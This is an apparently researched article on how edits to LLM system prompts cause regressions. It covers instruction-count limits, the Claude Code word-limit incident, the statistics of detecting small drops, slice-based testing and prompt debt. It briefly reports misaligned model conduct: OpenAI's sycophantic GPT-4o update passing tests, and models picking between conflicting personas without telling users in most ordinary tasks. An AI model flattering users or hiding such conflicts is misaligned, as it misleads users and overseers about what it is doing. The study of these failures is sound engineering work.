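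If these accounts are right, a contradiction may first make answers slower and more expensive, which a test of correctness would miss. Weaker models seem to need more help with following instructions. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite long lists of instructions, grouping related ones and adding a note on which takes priority in a conflict. The share of instructions followed then rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear difference for Sonnet 4.6.

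### Rules applied too widely

The assistant applied the shop's first refund rule too widely, even though the rule didn't contradict anything in the prompt. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar problem. Its prompt told the agent to be "THOROUGH" when gathering information and to get the "FULL picture" before replying. That had worked well with older models, which needed the instruction. With GPT-5, the agent searched repeatedly during small tasks when it already had enough information to answer. Cursor softened the wording, and the needless searches declined.

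OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5 already tends to gather plenty of context, so the instruction made it gather too much. This is plausible, but neither company published a test of it. If it is correct, the same sentence can have a suitable scope with one model and too broad a scope with the next, and a developer can't judge that scope from the text alone.

A rule about format can also affect the substance of an answer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments by Mittal in which a requirement on the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. The format may have left no room for working, though that is a guess. Models also followed the format rules 2% to 21% less often when Mittal gave them harder tasks. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions.

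Developers can try to prevent this by stating where a rule applies, as the shop did when it told the assistant to keep giving delivery dates. Some evidence suggests that models handle rules of limited scope better. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on drafting documents under rules that applied either to one section or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 with section rules and 0.71 with whole-document rules, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 and 0.65.

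That comparison is rough because the whole-document tasks had no outline and spread their rules differently. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, did as well as GPT-5.5 on these tasks, which suggests that performance on them depends on something besides general ability. The LLM judge that scored the content was also only moderately accurate when the researchers checked it against human judgments.

### Behaviour that the prompt never asked for

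A model meets some requirements by default, even though the prompt doesn't state them, so an edit to the prompt can stop the model from doing so without contradicting any instruction. Yang and colleagues tested how dependable these defaults are.

The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of the three tasks on which they also tested optimizers, such as giving travel advice. Some came from published prompts. A language model suggested others by imagining what could go wrong or by studying small models' mistakes. Three people selected the requirements they considered important. The researchers built a check for each of the 60 requirements, using a script or an LLM judge. On a sample, the LLM judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

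Each prompt stated 10 of its task's 20 requirements. The researchers treated the list as a circle and gave each prompt 10 consecutive requirements from a different starting point, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. This let them compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B did 22.6% worse on average when the prompt omitted a requirement. But in 41.1% of cases, they still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Yang and colleagues suspect that models have already learned common format habits in training, while special situations are hard to predict.

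The model's defaults for unstated requirements shifted with the rest of the prompt. The pass rate for an unstated requirement varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for a stated one. The prompts differed in which other requirements they stated, so this is fairly direct evidence that an instruction about one thing affects another. But part of the gap arises because the pass rate has little room to vary when the model nearly always meets a requirement.

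When the model changed, requirements left to its defaults were more likely to break than those stated in the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% of their accuracy in an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. After the move from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August one, outputs were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. In the published abstract, the researchers conclude that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to regress "across model or prompt changes". However, they counted regressions across model updates, and their evidence on prompt changes is how much results varied between prompts.

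Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the test prompt left them out. A developer who deletes such a rule while tidying a prompt may therefore see no change in the tests. But the behaviour then depends on the model's default, which a later edit or a new model may alter.

These models all date from 2024 or early 2025. The only reasoning model in the main comparison, o3-mini, met about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama did, so newer models may well have better defaults. Better defaults would help less if they still varied with the rest of the prompt.

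### More instructions than the model can follow

Yang and colleagues also tested an obvious remedy, stating every requirement in the prompt. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance fell by more than 5% for over a third of the requirements.

A few of these requirements conflicted. For example, a demand for skimmable product descriptions clashed with other formatting rules. But GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3% without any obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to a limited ability to follow instructions, but this explains little.

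Kutomanov tested this limit with rules that couldn't conflict. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model followed about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. So adding instructions can reduce accuracy even when they are simple and compatible.

Adding a rule does some harm simply because it gives the model another chance to fail. If a model follows each rule 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all of 10 rules in 82% of its answers, but all of 40 rules in only 45%. In this example, the new rules don't change how often the model follows the old ones. An edit has a side effect in the stricter sense only if the model starts to follow the old rules less often.

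Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured both effects. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules that a program could check, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The models followed a single rule about 72% of the time. Each additional rule reduced the average rate to 92.2% of its previous value, so the rate with *k* rules was roughly:

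0.72 × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight rules this gives 41%, so adding seven rules lowered compliance with the original one by about 31 percentage points. The models followed all eight rules in 5.7% of answers.

Vasileva also found that knowing a model had broken one rule barely helped predict whether it would break another. This does not necessarily contradict the conflicts that Anand and Chattaraj found, because Vasileva's test excluded combinations of rules that no answer could satisfy, which made up about 98% of the random draws at 12 rules.

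Anand and Chattaraj kept combinations of conflicting instructions, arguing that nobody screens real prompts for them. Their longest lists used 20 of the 22 instructions, and the JSON rule is incompatible with nine of the others, so a model that obeyed it had to break about eight more. That probably explains much of the fall in compliance, from about 96% with one instruction to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini with 20 instructions. The two studies are compatible if, in prompts that nobody has checked, conflicts cause much of the fall and the number of rules causes the rest.

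### Whether newer models still have the problem

The best-known test of long lists is IFScale. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best models included 68% of them when the list was at its longest, according to *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*

Newer models do much better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes how Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran it on newer models in May 2026. Three of the original models scored about the same as before, but the new ones did so well at 500 words that Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, though its score dipped at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at around 750.

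Arize concludes that developers can now write very long and detailed prompts. But including a word is an easy instruction to follow, because the words don't conflict with each other and a model can fit most of them in almost anywhere. Arize acknowledges that the test doesn't prove models will follow as many instructions of other kinds.

Rules that constrain the whole answer are still difficult for models to follow. In Vasileva's test, even the best model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in less than half of its answers once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. In *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests several requirements in multi-turn conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 14 models on the tasks a program could check, but it met every requirement in only 48.4% of them. These tests are deliberately awkward, and few products have rules like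 forbidding the letter "e".

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing an essay, most of them about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. Breaking one rule was enough to fail an essay, so compliance with each individual rule declined much less sharply. If all the rules were equally hard and failures were independent, the first three figures would correspond to following each rule about 99.4%, 98.6% and 96.5% of the time.

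Goldstein and colleagues measured this side effect most directly. They kept the number of rules for one section of a document fixed and added rules to the other sections in steps. Each step lowered GPT-5 nano's score for the section with the fixed number of rules by an average of 5.5%. The average loss was 1.5% for GPT-5.5, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.4% for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3.

Better models have greatly reduced side effects where the rules are simple or apply to separate parts of an answer, but much less where many rules constrain the same text. A company that runs a small model to save money can expect more side effects than the results for frontier models suggest.

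Most production prompts also contain far fewer than 500 rules. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words but only about 12 requirements each. Compliance generally fell as the instructions got longer or included more requirements. According to Kutomanov's review, even the best model at the time fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Several of the requirements applied only under certain conditions or concerned tool use, which a test that checks whether certain words appear doesn't cover.

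### Wording, order and emphasis

An edit can change a model's behaviour even when it doesn't change the meaning of any rule. Eliav cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which differences in spacing, separators and capital letters changed some models' accuracy by up to 76 points.

Eliav's own tests on five newer models found much smaller effects in all but one. For those four, writing the rules as prose or a table instead of plain lines changed compliance by no more than about 2.5 points at 40 and 80 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash did 18.1 points worse with prose at 40 rules, often because it returned a fragment of its own checking instead of an essay. Someone who converted a list of rules into paragraphs to make it more readable could cause a serious regression with that model but not with the others.

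Moving rules from the system prompt to the user's message can also change how many of them a model follows. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, the share followed rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

The evidence on whether the order of rules matters is mixed. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models broke rules late in the list more often than early ones, especially when there were 150 to 200 rules. Vasileva found that order had almost no effect with 12 rules or fewer. In an older study that Kutomanov describes, some models favoured the start of a list and others the end. Inserting a paragraph near the top of a long prompt may therefore weaken the rules below it, but this would need to be tested on the model in question.

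Even paraphrasing a prompt risks changing a model's behaviour. Kutomanov's review includes a test by Dong and colleagues that presented each task in several close variants, some reworded and some with a distracting addition. A model got credit for a task only if it succeeded on every variant. GPT-5, the most consistent model, scored 18.3% lower than on the ordinary version of the test. Random failures would cause some of that drop even if wording made no difference.

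Adding emphasis is a common way to make a model obey a rule it has been ignoring, but it can make the model apply the rule too often. Anthropic warns in its documentation, as quoted in *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026), that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. A line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." may have been necessary before, but it may now make these models use the tool too often. Anthropic advises toning down such language. Like the Cursor example, this advice comes from a company's experience with its own customers and prompts, with no published measurements.

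*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) came closest to testing this on a production prompt. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and removed 22 of them one at a time. Mason used 22 test messages, one for each removed block, to measure how well Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions. Removing the ban on time estimates lowered the average score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average appears to cover all 22 messages. If it does, failing the removed block's own test could account for at most 0.045 of the drop, and the rest must have come from the model following other instructions less well.

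The effect depended on the language of the prompt. In a Spanish translation, removing the same block raised the average by 0.078. Mason's explanation is that commands such as "NEVER" carry a different social force in different languages, and that models have learned this from their training text. To test this, Mason rewrote three blocks of the Spanish prompt as plain statements, for example changing an order to use a tool into a note that the tool is available. The results moved towards the English pattern, and the effects of some instructions Mason hadn't rewritten changed too.

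This is suggestive, but the study used a small model, ran each test three times and let the model grade some of its own answers. In English, every removal lowered the score. That could mean all 22 blocks support one another, as Mason believes, but the same pattern would appear if the complete prompt had scored unusually high by chance in the baseline runs. Running the complete prompt a few dozen more times would show which explanation is right.

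## Whether tests before release catch the regressions that matter

An edit can damage behaviour its author didn't consider, so a team depends on its tests to find the damage. In April 2026, Anthropic tested a change to Claude Code's system prompt for several weeks, found no regression, released it and withdrew it four days later. A broader set of tests found the fault that the earlier testing had missed, so the case can be used to argue both for and against evaluation suites.

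### The length limit in Claude Code

The edit was a response to Claude Opus 4.7, which was noticeably wordier than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce it through training and product design, and also added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail".

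None of the evaluations run in those weeks showed a regression, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The company was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse, and as part of that work engineers ran more ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April and concluded that, combined with other prompt changes, it had hurt coding quality.

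Anthropic doesn't explain how a word limit led to worse code. The model may work through part of a problem in the text between tool calls, in which case the limit would have cut that work short. A format rule may have done the same to the arithmetic answers in Mittal's experiments. Anthropic wrote the limit to correct a habit of Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

### Two earlier faults and an outside audit

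The complaints had started about six weeks before the length limit existed, and two other changes explain many of them. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug discarded the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude continued without a record of why it was doing what it was doing. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

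Both faults were gone by 16 April, so they can't have hidden the effect of the length limit during its four days in use. But they did confuse the investigation, because the three changes affected different users at different times and together looked like a general decline. At first Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and a complaint about the length limit would not have stood out among them. Fortune (2026) reported that some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

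The tests had failed in different ways. Anthropic's evaluations did show slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company thought the faster answers were worth it, and users disagreed. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product because it appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 on his own computer and estimated that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones.

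Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, had published an audit of the decline, and TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* covered the audit in early April. The audit, posted by benvanik (2026) as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, analyses 6,852 session files. Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit. After 8 March, it read 2.0, and a third of its edits were to files it hadn't recently read.

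InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that these symptoms fit all three causes Anthropic gave. But the audit can't reflect the length limit, because its data end on 1 April, 15 days before the limit shipped. The data include at most a week of the caching bug, so the audit is mostly evidence about reduced reasoning. Even that match is imperfect, because the decline began in mid-February, before Anthropic changed the default effort. The user's work also changed in early March, from a few sessions at once to ten or more. The audit links the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting affects only the display, not the reasoning itself.

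After the investigation, Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep using ablations to learn what each line does. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and it told developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they were meant for. It also promised that more staff would use the same build as the public, and that any change that might make the agent less capable would get a longer trial and a gradual rollout.

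### How many cases it takes to see a 3% drop

Anthropic hasn't published the size of the evaluation that showed the 3% drop, or said whether the figure means percentage points. If it does, a drop from 80% to 77%, for example, would take far more test cases to detect than most suites have.

Each run either passes or fails. For a version with pass rate *p*, the variance of one run is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.160 at 80% and 0.177 at 77%. If the team runs each version *n* times on separate cases, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, is:

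SE = √((0.160 + 0.177) / n)

If the team treats a difference as real only when it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, an edit that changes nothing will cause a false alarm 5% of the time. To catch a real fall four times out of five, the team needs the true fall to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in total. For the fall of 0.03, the standard error can therefore be at most 0.0107, which requires about 2,900 cases for each version. The same calculation gave the figure of 430 runs for a fall from 95% to 90%.

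Running both versions on the same cases is much more efficient. Some cases are so easy that both versions pass and others so hard that both fail, and in a paired comparison these cancel out. Only the cases that change verdict matter. Suppose 10% of them do, with 6.5% going from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass, for a net fall of 3 points. Each case now contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference, with a variance of 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.099. The standard error becomes:

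SE = √(0.099 / n)

Setting this to 0.0107 gives about 860 cases. The saving depends on how many cases change verdict. If 20% changed, the team would need about twice as many cases.

Even 860 cases is a lot for teams that start with 20 to 100. With 200 paired cases and the same 10% of verdicts changing, a team can reliably detect a fall of about 6 points or more. A fall of 3 points would mean that 13 cases got worse and 7 got better. Twenty coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 26% of the time, so the team would have no good reason to blame the edit. The team would catch a real 3-point fall only about one time in four.

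A test that finds no regression can still miss one. If 10% of 200 paired cases change verdict but the gains and losses cancel out, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4.4 percentage points to an equal gain. A team that needs more assurance can decide in advance how much loss it would tolerate, and release an edit only if the data rule out a larger loss. With a tolerance of 3 points, a one-sided 5% risk of error and the same share of cases changing verdict, an edit with no true net effect needs about 690 paired cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

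### False alarms

A broad suite also produces false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent checks on a harmless edit, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Checks that share cases aren't fully independent, which lowers the figure somewhat, but a team that also tests the removal of many different lines makes far more than 20 comparisons.

One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each check. If each of the 20 has a 0.25% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm falls to about 5%. But catching the 3-point fall in any one check then takes about 1,640 paired cases instead of 860. Alternatively, the team can repeat any check that raises an alarm, using fresh cases, and act only if the result recurs. This also lowers the overall risk to about 5%, and it adds little testing because most checks need only one round. However, if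 each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the chance that both detect it is only 64%.

This matters for the Claude Code case because the drop appeared on one of an unknown number of evaluations, during a search through the lines of a long prompt. A single 3% drop found that way could easily be chance. The drop is more convincing because it appeared for both Opus models, though both were run on the same evaluation and may have failed on the same odd cases. Anthropic didn't need strong proof to remove the line, since the only downside was somewhat longer output. Drawing a lesson about testing requires stronger evidence, and the published account doesn't include the counts needed to tell whether the drop was chance.

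### Why one run of each case is not enough

A single run also doesn't show how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get every repeat and every variant right, their average fell to 85.8%. Given several tries, the same five could manage every family, so they lacked consistency rather than ability.

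That gap is probably wider than it would be on everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which matters little to a support bot that only handles text.

But the same effect can hide a regression. Suppose the kitchenware shop's old prompt always fails the same tenth of the cases and always passes the rest, while the edited prompt fails each case one time in ten. Most customers used to get a correct answer every time and now sometimes don't, but both versions score about 90% when each case is run once. If each case has to pass three times in a row, as in the shop's suite, the old prompt still scores 90% and the new one scores 73%.

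Repeated runs also help a team estimate how much of a difference is noise. The simplest check is to run the old prompt twice and count how many cases change verdict. If 8% change without an edit and 10% change after one, most of the changes after the edit would have happened anyway.

Averaging several runs of each case removes much of that noise. In this example, with five runs of each case under both prompts, the team could detect the 3-point fall with about 310 cases instead of 860. It would need more runs overall, about 1,500 for each version, but the extra machine time usually costs less than finding and labelling another 550 cases. But running the same 20 refund questions a thousand times gives a very precise result for those questions and no information about gift orders.

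### Slices, and software that finds them

A small suite can still catch some regressions that look small in the total. If an edit damages only one kind of request, and that kind makes up a tenth of the cases, a 3-point fall in the total is a 30-point fall in that slice, which 40 cases of that kind are enough to detect. The shop found its delivery problem this way. But a slice of 40 can't reveal a fall much smaller than 13 points, and this method works only if the team has grouped the affected cases together.

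The shop grouped its cases by topic. Grouping is harder for a coding agent because two bug reports about the same part of a program may require quite different work. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) describe software that finds the groups itself and then predicts where a change has made the agent worse, so that a team with little time can test those groups first. They tried it on 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent, mini-SWE-agent, receives a report and the project's code and writes a fix, which counts as a success if it passes all the tests for that bug.

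CASPER uses the agent's logs from before the change to describe each case with ten measurements of what the agent did, such as the share of steps it spent on testing and how far it concentrated its edits on one file. An evolutionary search then divides the cases into slices. It starts with random groupings, combines and alters them over thousands of rounds, and keeps the ones that score best. A grouping scores well if the agent behaved similarly within each slice, behaved differently across slices, and either solved nearly all the cases in a slice or failed nearly all of them. The slices had between 5 and 19 cases each.

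After a change, CASPER runs one to four cases from each slice with the new version. A statistical model trained on the old logs estimates the agent's chance of success from its behaviour, and CASPER measures how far that estimate has moved. Classifiers trained on other changes use the difference in failures to label each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged. CASPER lists the regressed slices first, starting with the largest shifts, and the team can then run those in full.

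Muse and colleagues tested the method on two changes of model and on two edits that mini-SWE-agent's developers had made to its prompts. They tested both edits on Devstral Small 2, an open model. After one edit, which mainly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the submission command, the share of bugs solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. If a team had tested each version on a different 500 cases, this fall would have just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so even a substantial regression is hard to confirm without pairing.

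The other edit replaced a strict text format for commands with ordinary tool calls. The share of bugs solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, a gain large enough that almost anyone would release the edit, but 12 of the 60 slices got worse.

CASPER's rankings scored 8% to 49% better than a random order on a measure of how early the regressed slices appear. For the two prompt edits, the gain was 27% to 49%. Random order is a weak baseline, which Muse and colleagues used because they found no existing method to compare against. A stronger baseline would run the same few cases from each slice and rank the slices by their number of new failures. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much CASPER's analysis of the agent's behaviour adds to the test results alone.

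The definition of a regressed slice is also loose, since one extra failure is enough. CASPER makes this worse by grouping cases that all happened to pass in one run. Suppose the agent solves each of ten cases 95% of the time and solved all ten before the change. On a second run with the same prompt, it will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time, and the slice will count as regressed. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which reduces this problem but may not remove it, and they report no repeated runs. Some of the 12 slices may therefore be noise. Running the old prompt again would show how many slices regress without an edit.

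### When the judge changes

When a test suite uses an LLM judge, the scoring can change as well as the prompt, because the team may move the judge to a newer model or the provider may retire the old one.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) replaced the model behind an LLM judge while keeping the prompt fixed. The judges graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the paper compared their grades with human ones. With one prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. With another prompt, which took the judge through a list of questions about the passage, the same replacement raised agreement on that dataset from 39.0% to 45.1%. Whether a newer model is a better or worse judge therefore depends on the prompt written for the old one.

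Small updates caused fewer regressions. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the regression rate (how often the newer judge got wrong what the older one had got right) was only 2.3% with the simpler prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often overall than version 3.1 did, but it still made new mistakes, with a regression rate of 5.7%. Yu and colleagues studied only search results, so these figures are a poor guide to how a judge of refund promises would change.

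The shop's judge passed 94% of good replies and wrongly passed 10% of bad ones. If 80% of the assistant's replies are good, the measured pass rate is 77.2%. If a newer, stricter judge passed 88% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, the measured pass rate for the same replies would be 71.4%. A team that changed the judge and the prompt in the same week would see the pass rate fall by almost 6 points and would probably blame the prompt.

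The team can avoid this by keeping the old replies and rescoring them with the new judge, so that the same judge scores the replies from both versions of the prompt.

Even a judge that never changes makes small regressions harder to detect. The shop's original judge passes some of the new failures and fails some good replies whatever the prompt, so a true fall of 3 points appears as about 2.5. Detecting the smaller fall takes about 40% more test cases.

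### Whether testing failed or the suite was too narrow

InfoQ concludes that Anthropic's suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop. That is InfoQ's description, not Anthropic's, and it combines two possible faults. The suite may have had no tasks of the kind the edit damaged, or it may have had too few of them. If the original evaluations had only a few hundred comparable cases, they would probably have missed a 3-point drop even with exactly the right tasks. Anthropic's promise of a broader suite addresses the first fault, but it addresses the second only if the added evaluations are large.

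In support of the more pessimistic reading, all three faults reached users, whose complaints started the investigation. Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had also passed its tests a year earlier. But the evaluations did show a drawback to medium effort, and the caching bug was a software fault triggered by idle sessions, which nobody had thought to test. Only the length limit fits the claim that weeks of evaluations gave a team false confidence about a prompt.

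Even there, tests were needed to find the cause, because user complaints couldn't identify it. A user whose agent writes worse code can't tell whether the problem is the model, a bug or a sentence about word counts in the system prompt. The ablations traced the loss to that one line, so Anthropic could remove it and keep Opus 4.7 and the rest of the new prompt.

On balance, the case seems to support the argument for better test suites, but it is only one case, and the engineers who ran the broader suite already knew that users were unhappy and were looking for a cause. If they had seen the same 3% drop on one evaluation in early April, they might have attributed it to chance or accepted it in exchange for shorter answers, as the company had accepted a small loss for faster ones in March. More tests would have prevented the release only if someone had decided beforehand how large a drop should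 block it.

Developers who work alongside a coding agent usually notice when it gets worse, but a Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ points out that in an automated pipeline the drop can go unnoticed until several tasks later. A company whose agent runs unattended overnight can't rely on complaints to prompt an investigation within days, so it has more reason to pay for the extra 660 cases.

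## What accumulated special-case rules cost and how they are removed

Anthropic's engineers tested Claude Code without its word limit to find the cause of user complaints. Most lines in a long prompt are never tested this way. A developer adds a line after a failure and leaves it in once the failure stops or seems to stop.

### How rules pile up

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% of developers had changed their coding agents' rules to correct a mistake, most often by adding a prohibition. Anthropic similarly recommends updating Claude Code's instruction file when Claude makes the same mistake twice or when users repeat a correction from an earlier session, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026).

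When a rule doesn't fix a failure, the developer repeats the rule more sternly, often in capital letters. In *You can’t be model agnostic if you’re hand-tuning prompts*, published in June 2026, Breunig calls the result "prompt debt", after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that slow down later work. Claude Fable's prompt states one copyright rule six times, under headings that include "hard limits" and "critical reminders". Claude Code's prompt has seven instructions to return multiple tool calls in a single response. ChatGPT's image prompts used to include eight instructions not to reply after generating an image, because the model's training had taught it to keep the conversation going.

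Neither of the Claude counts comes from a prompt that Anthropic publishes. The Fable text was leaked. Anthropic's published prompts leave out most tool instructions, and at least two of the six copyright passages are in sections about search. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork (Willison, 2026). Claude Code's prompt is still easy to obtain because Anthropic includes it in the package that users install, and Mason extracted a copy from there. OpenAI keeps the prompt for its Codex command-line tool as a text file in a public repository.

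Rules are harder to delete than to add. Chakrabarti found that the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers deleted rules mainly because they had gone out of date. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule is there and are afraid to touch it. Consistent with this, developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Chakrabarti estimates that about three quarters of instructions would stay forever if nobody rewrote the whole file. Rewrites don't solve the problem for long. In 52 files, the instruction count grew by 2.8% per commit before the first big rewrite and by 4.8% per commit afterwards.

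Hassanzadeh Aliabadi saw the same thing in a personal repository that three AI agents edited every day. In two weeks the main rule file grew from 916 words to 3,543. An automatic length limit shortened it, but many of the rules moved into other files. Total rule text peaked at 17,366 words. A manual clean-up cut it by 32%, but it grew again by 27% in the next three weeks.

### What the extra rules cost

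According to Breunig, the first symptom of prompt debt is slower work, because quick fixes start to break earlier ones. Then the prompt becomes so tangled that colleagues can't follow it. Eventually the product is tied to one model, because the fixes correct that model's particular behavior. Breunig argues mostly from experience, but the first symptom fits the evidence that added rules can make a model follow the existing ones less well.

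Contradictions also build up, and users rarely learn about them from the model. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models given two incompatible personas. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether they could satisfy both, but in only 22% when given an ordinary task. Another 36% of the ordinary-task responses mentioned some tension, and 42% gave no hint of a problem. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one of two conflicting rules arbitrarily.

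A team can find many contradictions by looking for them. Mason judged that a simple program could have caught 20 of the 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt, including all four direct contradictions. Mason also had a series of language models read the prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and note anything interesting, which produced 152 observations for about $0.27 in API fees. According to a correction from October 2026, nobody recorded a human verdict on each observation, so it isn't clear how many were real faults.

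Researchers have measured the effects of extra instructions most directly with coding agents' instruction files, because they can run the same task with and without the file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that these files significantly increased the number of steps and the cost, but did not significantly affect success in any single repository. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi puts the rise in token costs at more than 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit to correctness in three Python repositories, although the experiment could have missed an effect of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context did reduce wasted runs of the full test suite. Chakrabarti cites a study in which agents worked faster in repositories that had an instruction file.

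Whether longer instruction files make agents follow instructions less reliably is also disputed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) covered 1,650 sessions and found no statistically significant effect of a file's length, order or contradictions on how well agents followed instructions. This finding is strong evidence against the boldest claims about prompt debt. But instruction files mostly contain build commands and coding conventions, and a system prompt full of corrections to the model's behaviour may well do more harm.

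### The case for short prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic now advise developers to cut old instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66% in a sample of internal tests on coding agents. OpenAI calls these figures directional and doesn't describe what it removed.

Anthropic measured no loss on its coding evaluations after cutting Claude Code's prompt by over 80% for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Under the old prompt, Claude was to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some users and for very complex code, but accepted the trade-off because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. It has since replaced these prohibitions with one general instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", including how heavily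 it is commented. This instruction also covers the cases that the prohibitions got wrong.

Anthropic moved part of the 80%, its instructions for code review and verification, into skills. It also deleted the duplicates of rules that appeared in both the system prompt and a tool description, because newer models no longer need the repetition.

Old rules can do harm when a new model already follows them by default. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and "can degrade output quality". Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, so an old instruction against bullet points can suppress a list that the answer needs. Similarly, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests that developers revisit lines such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default.

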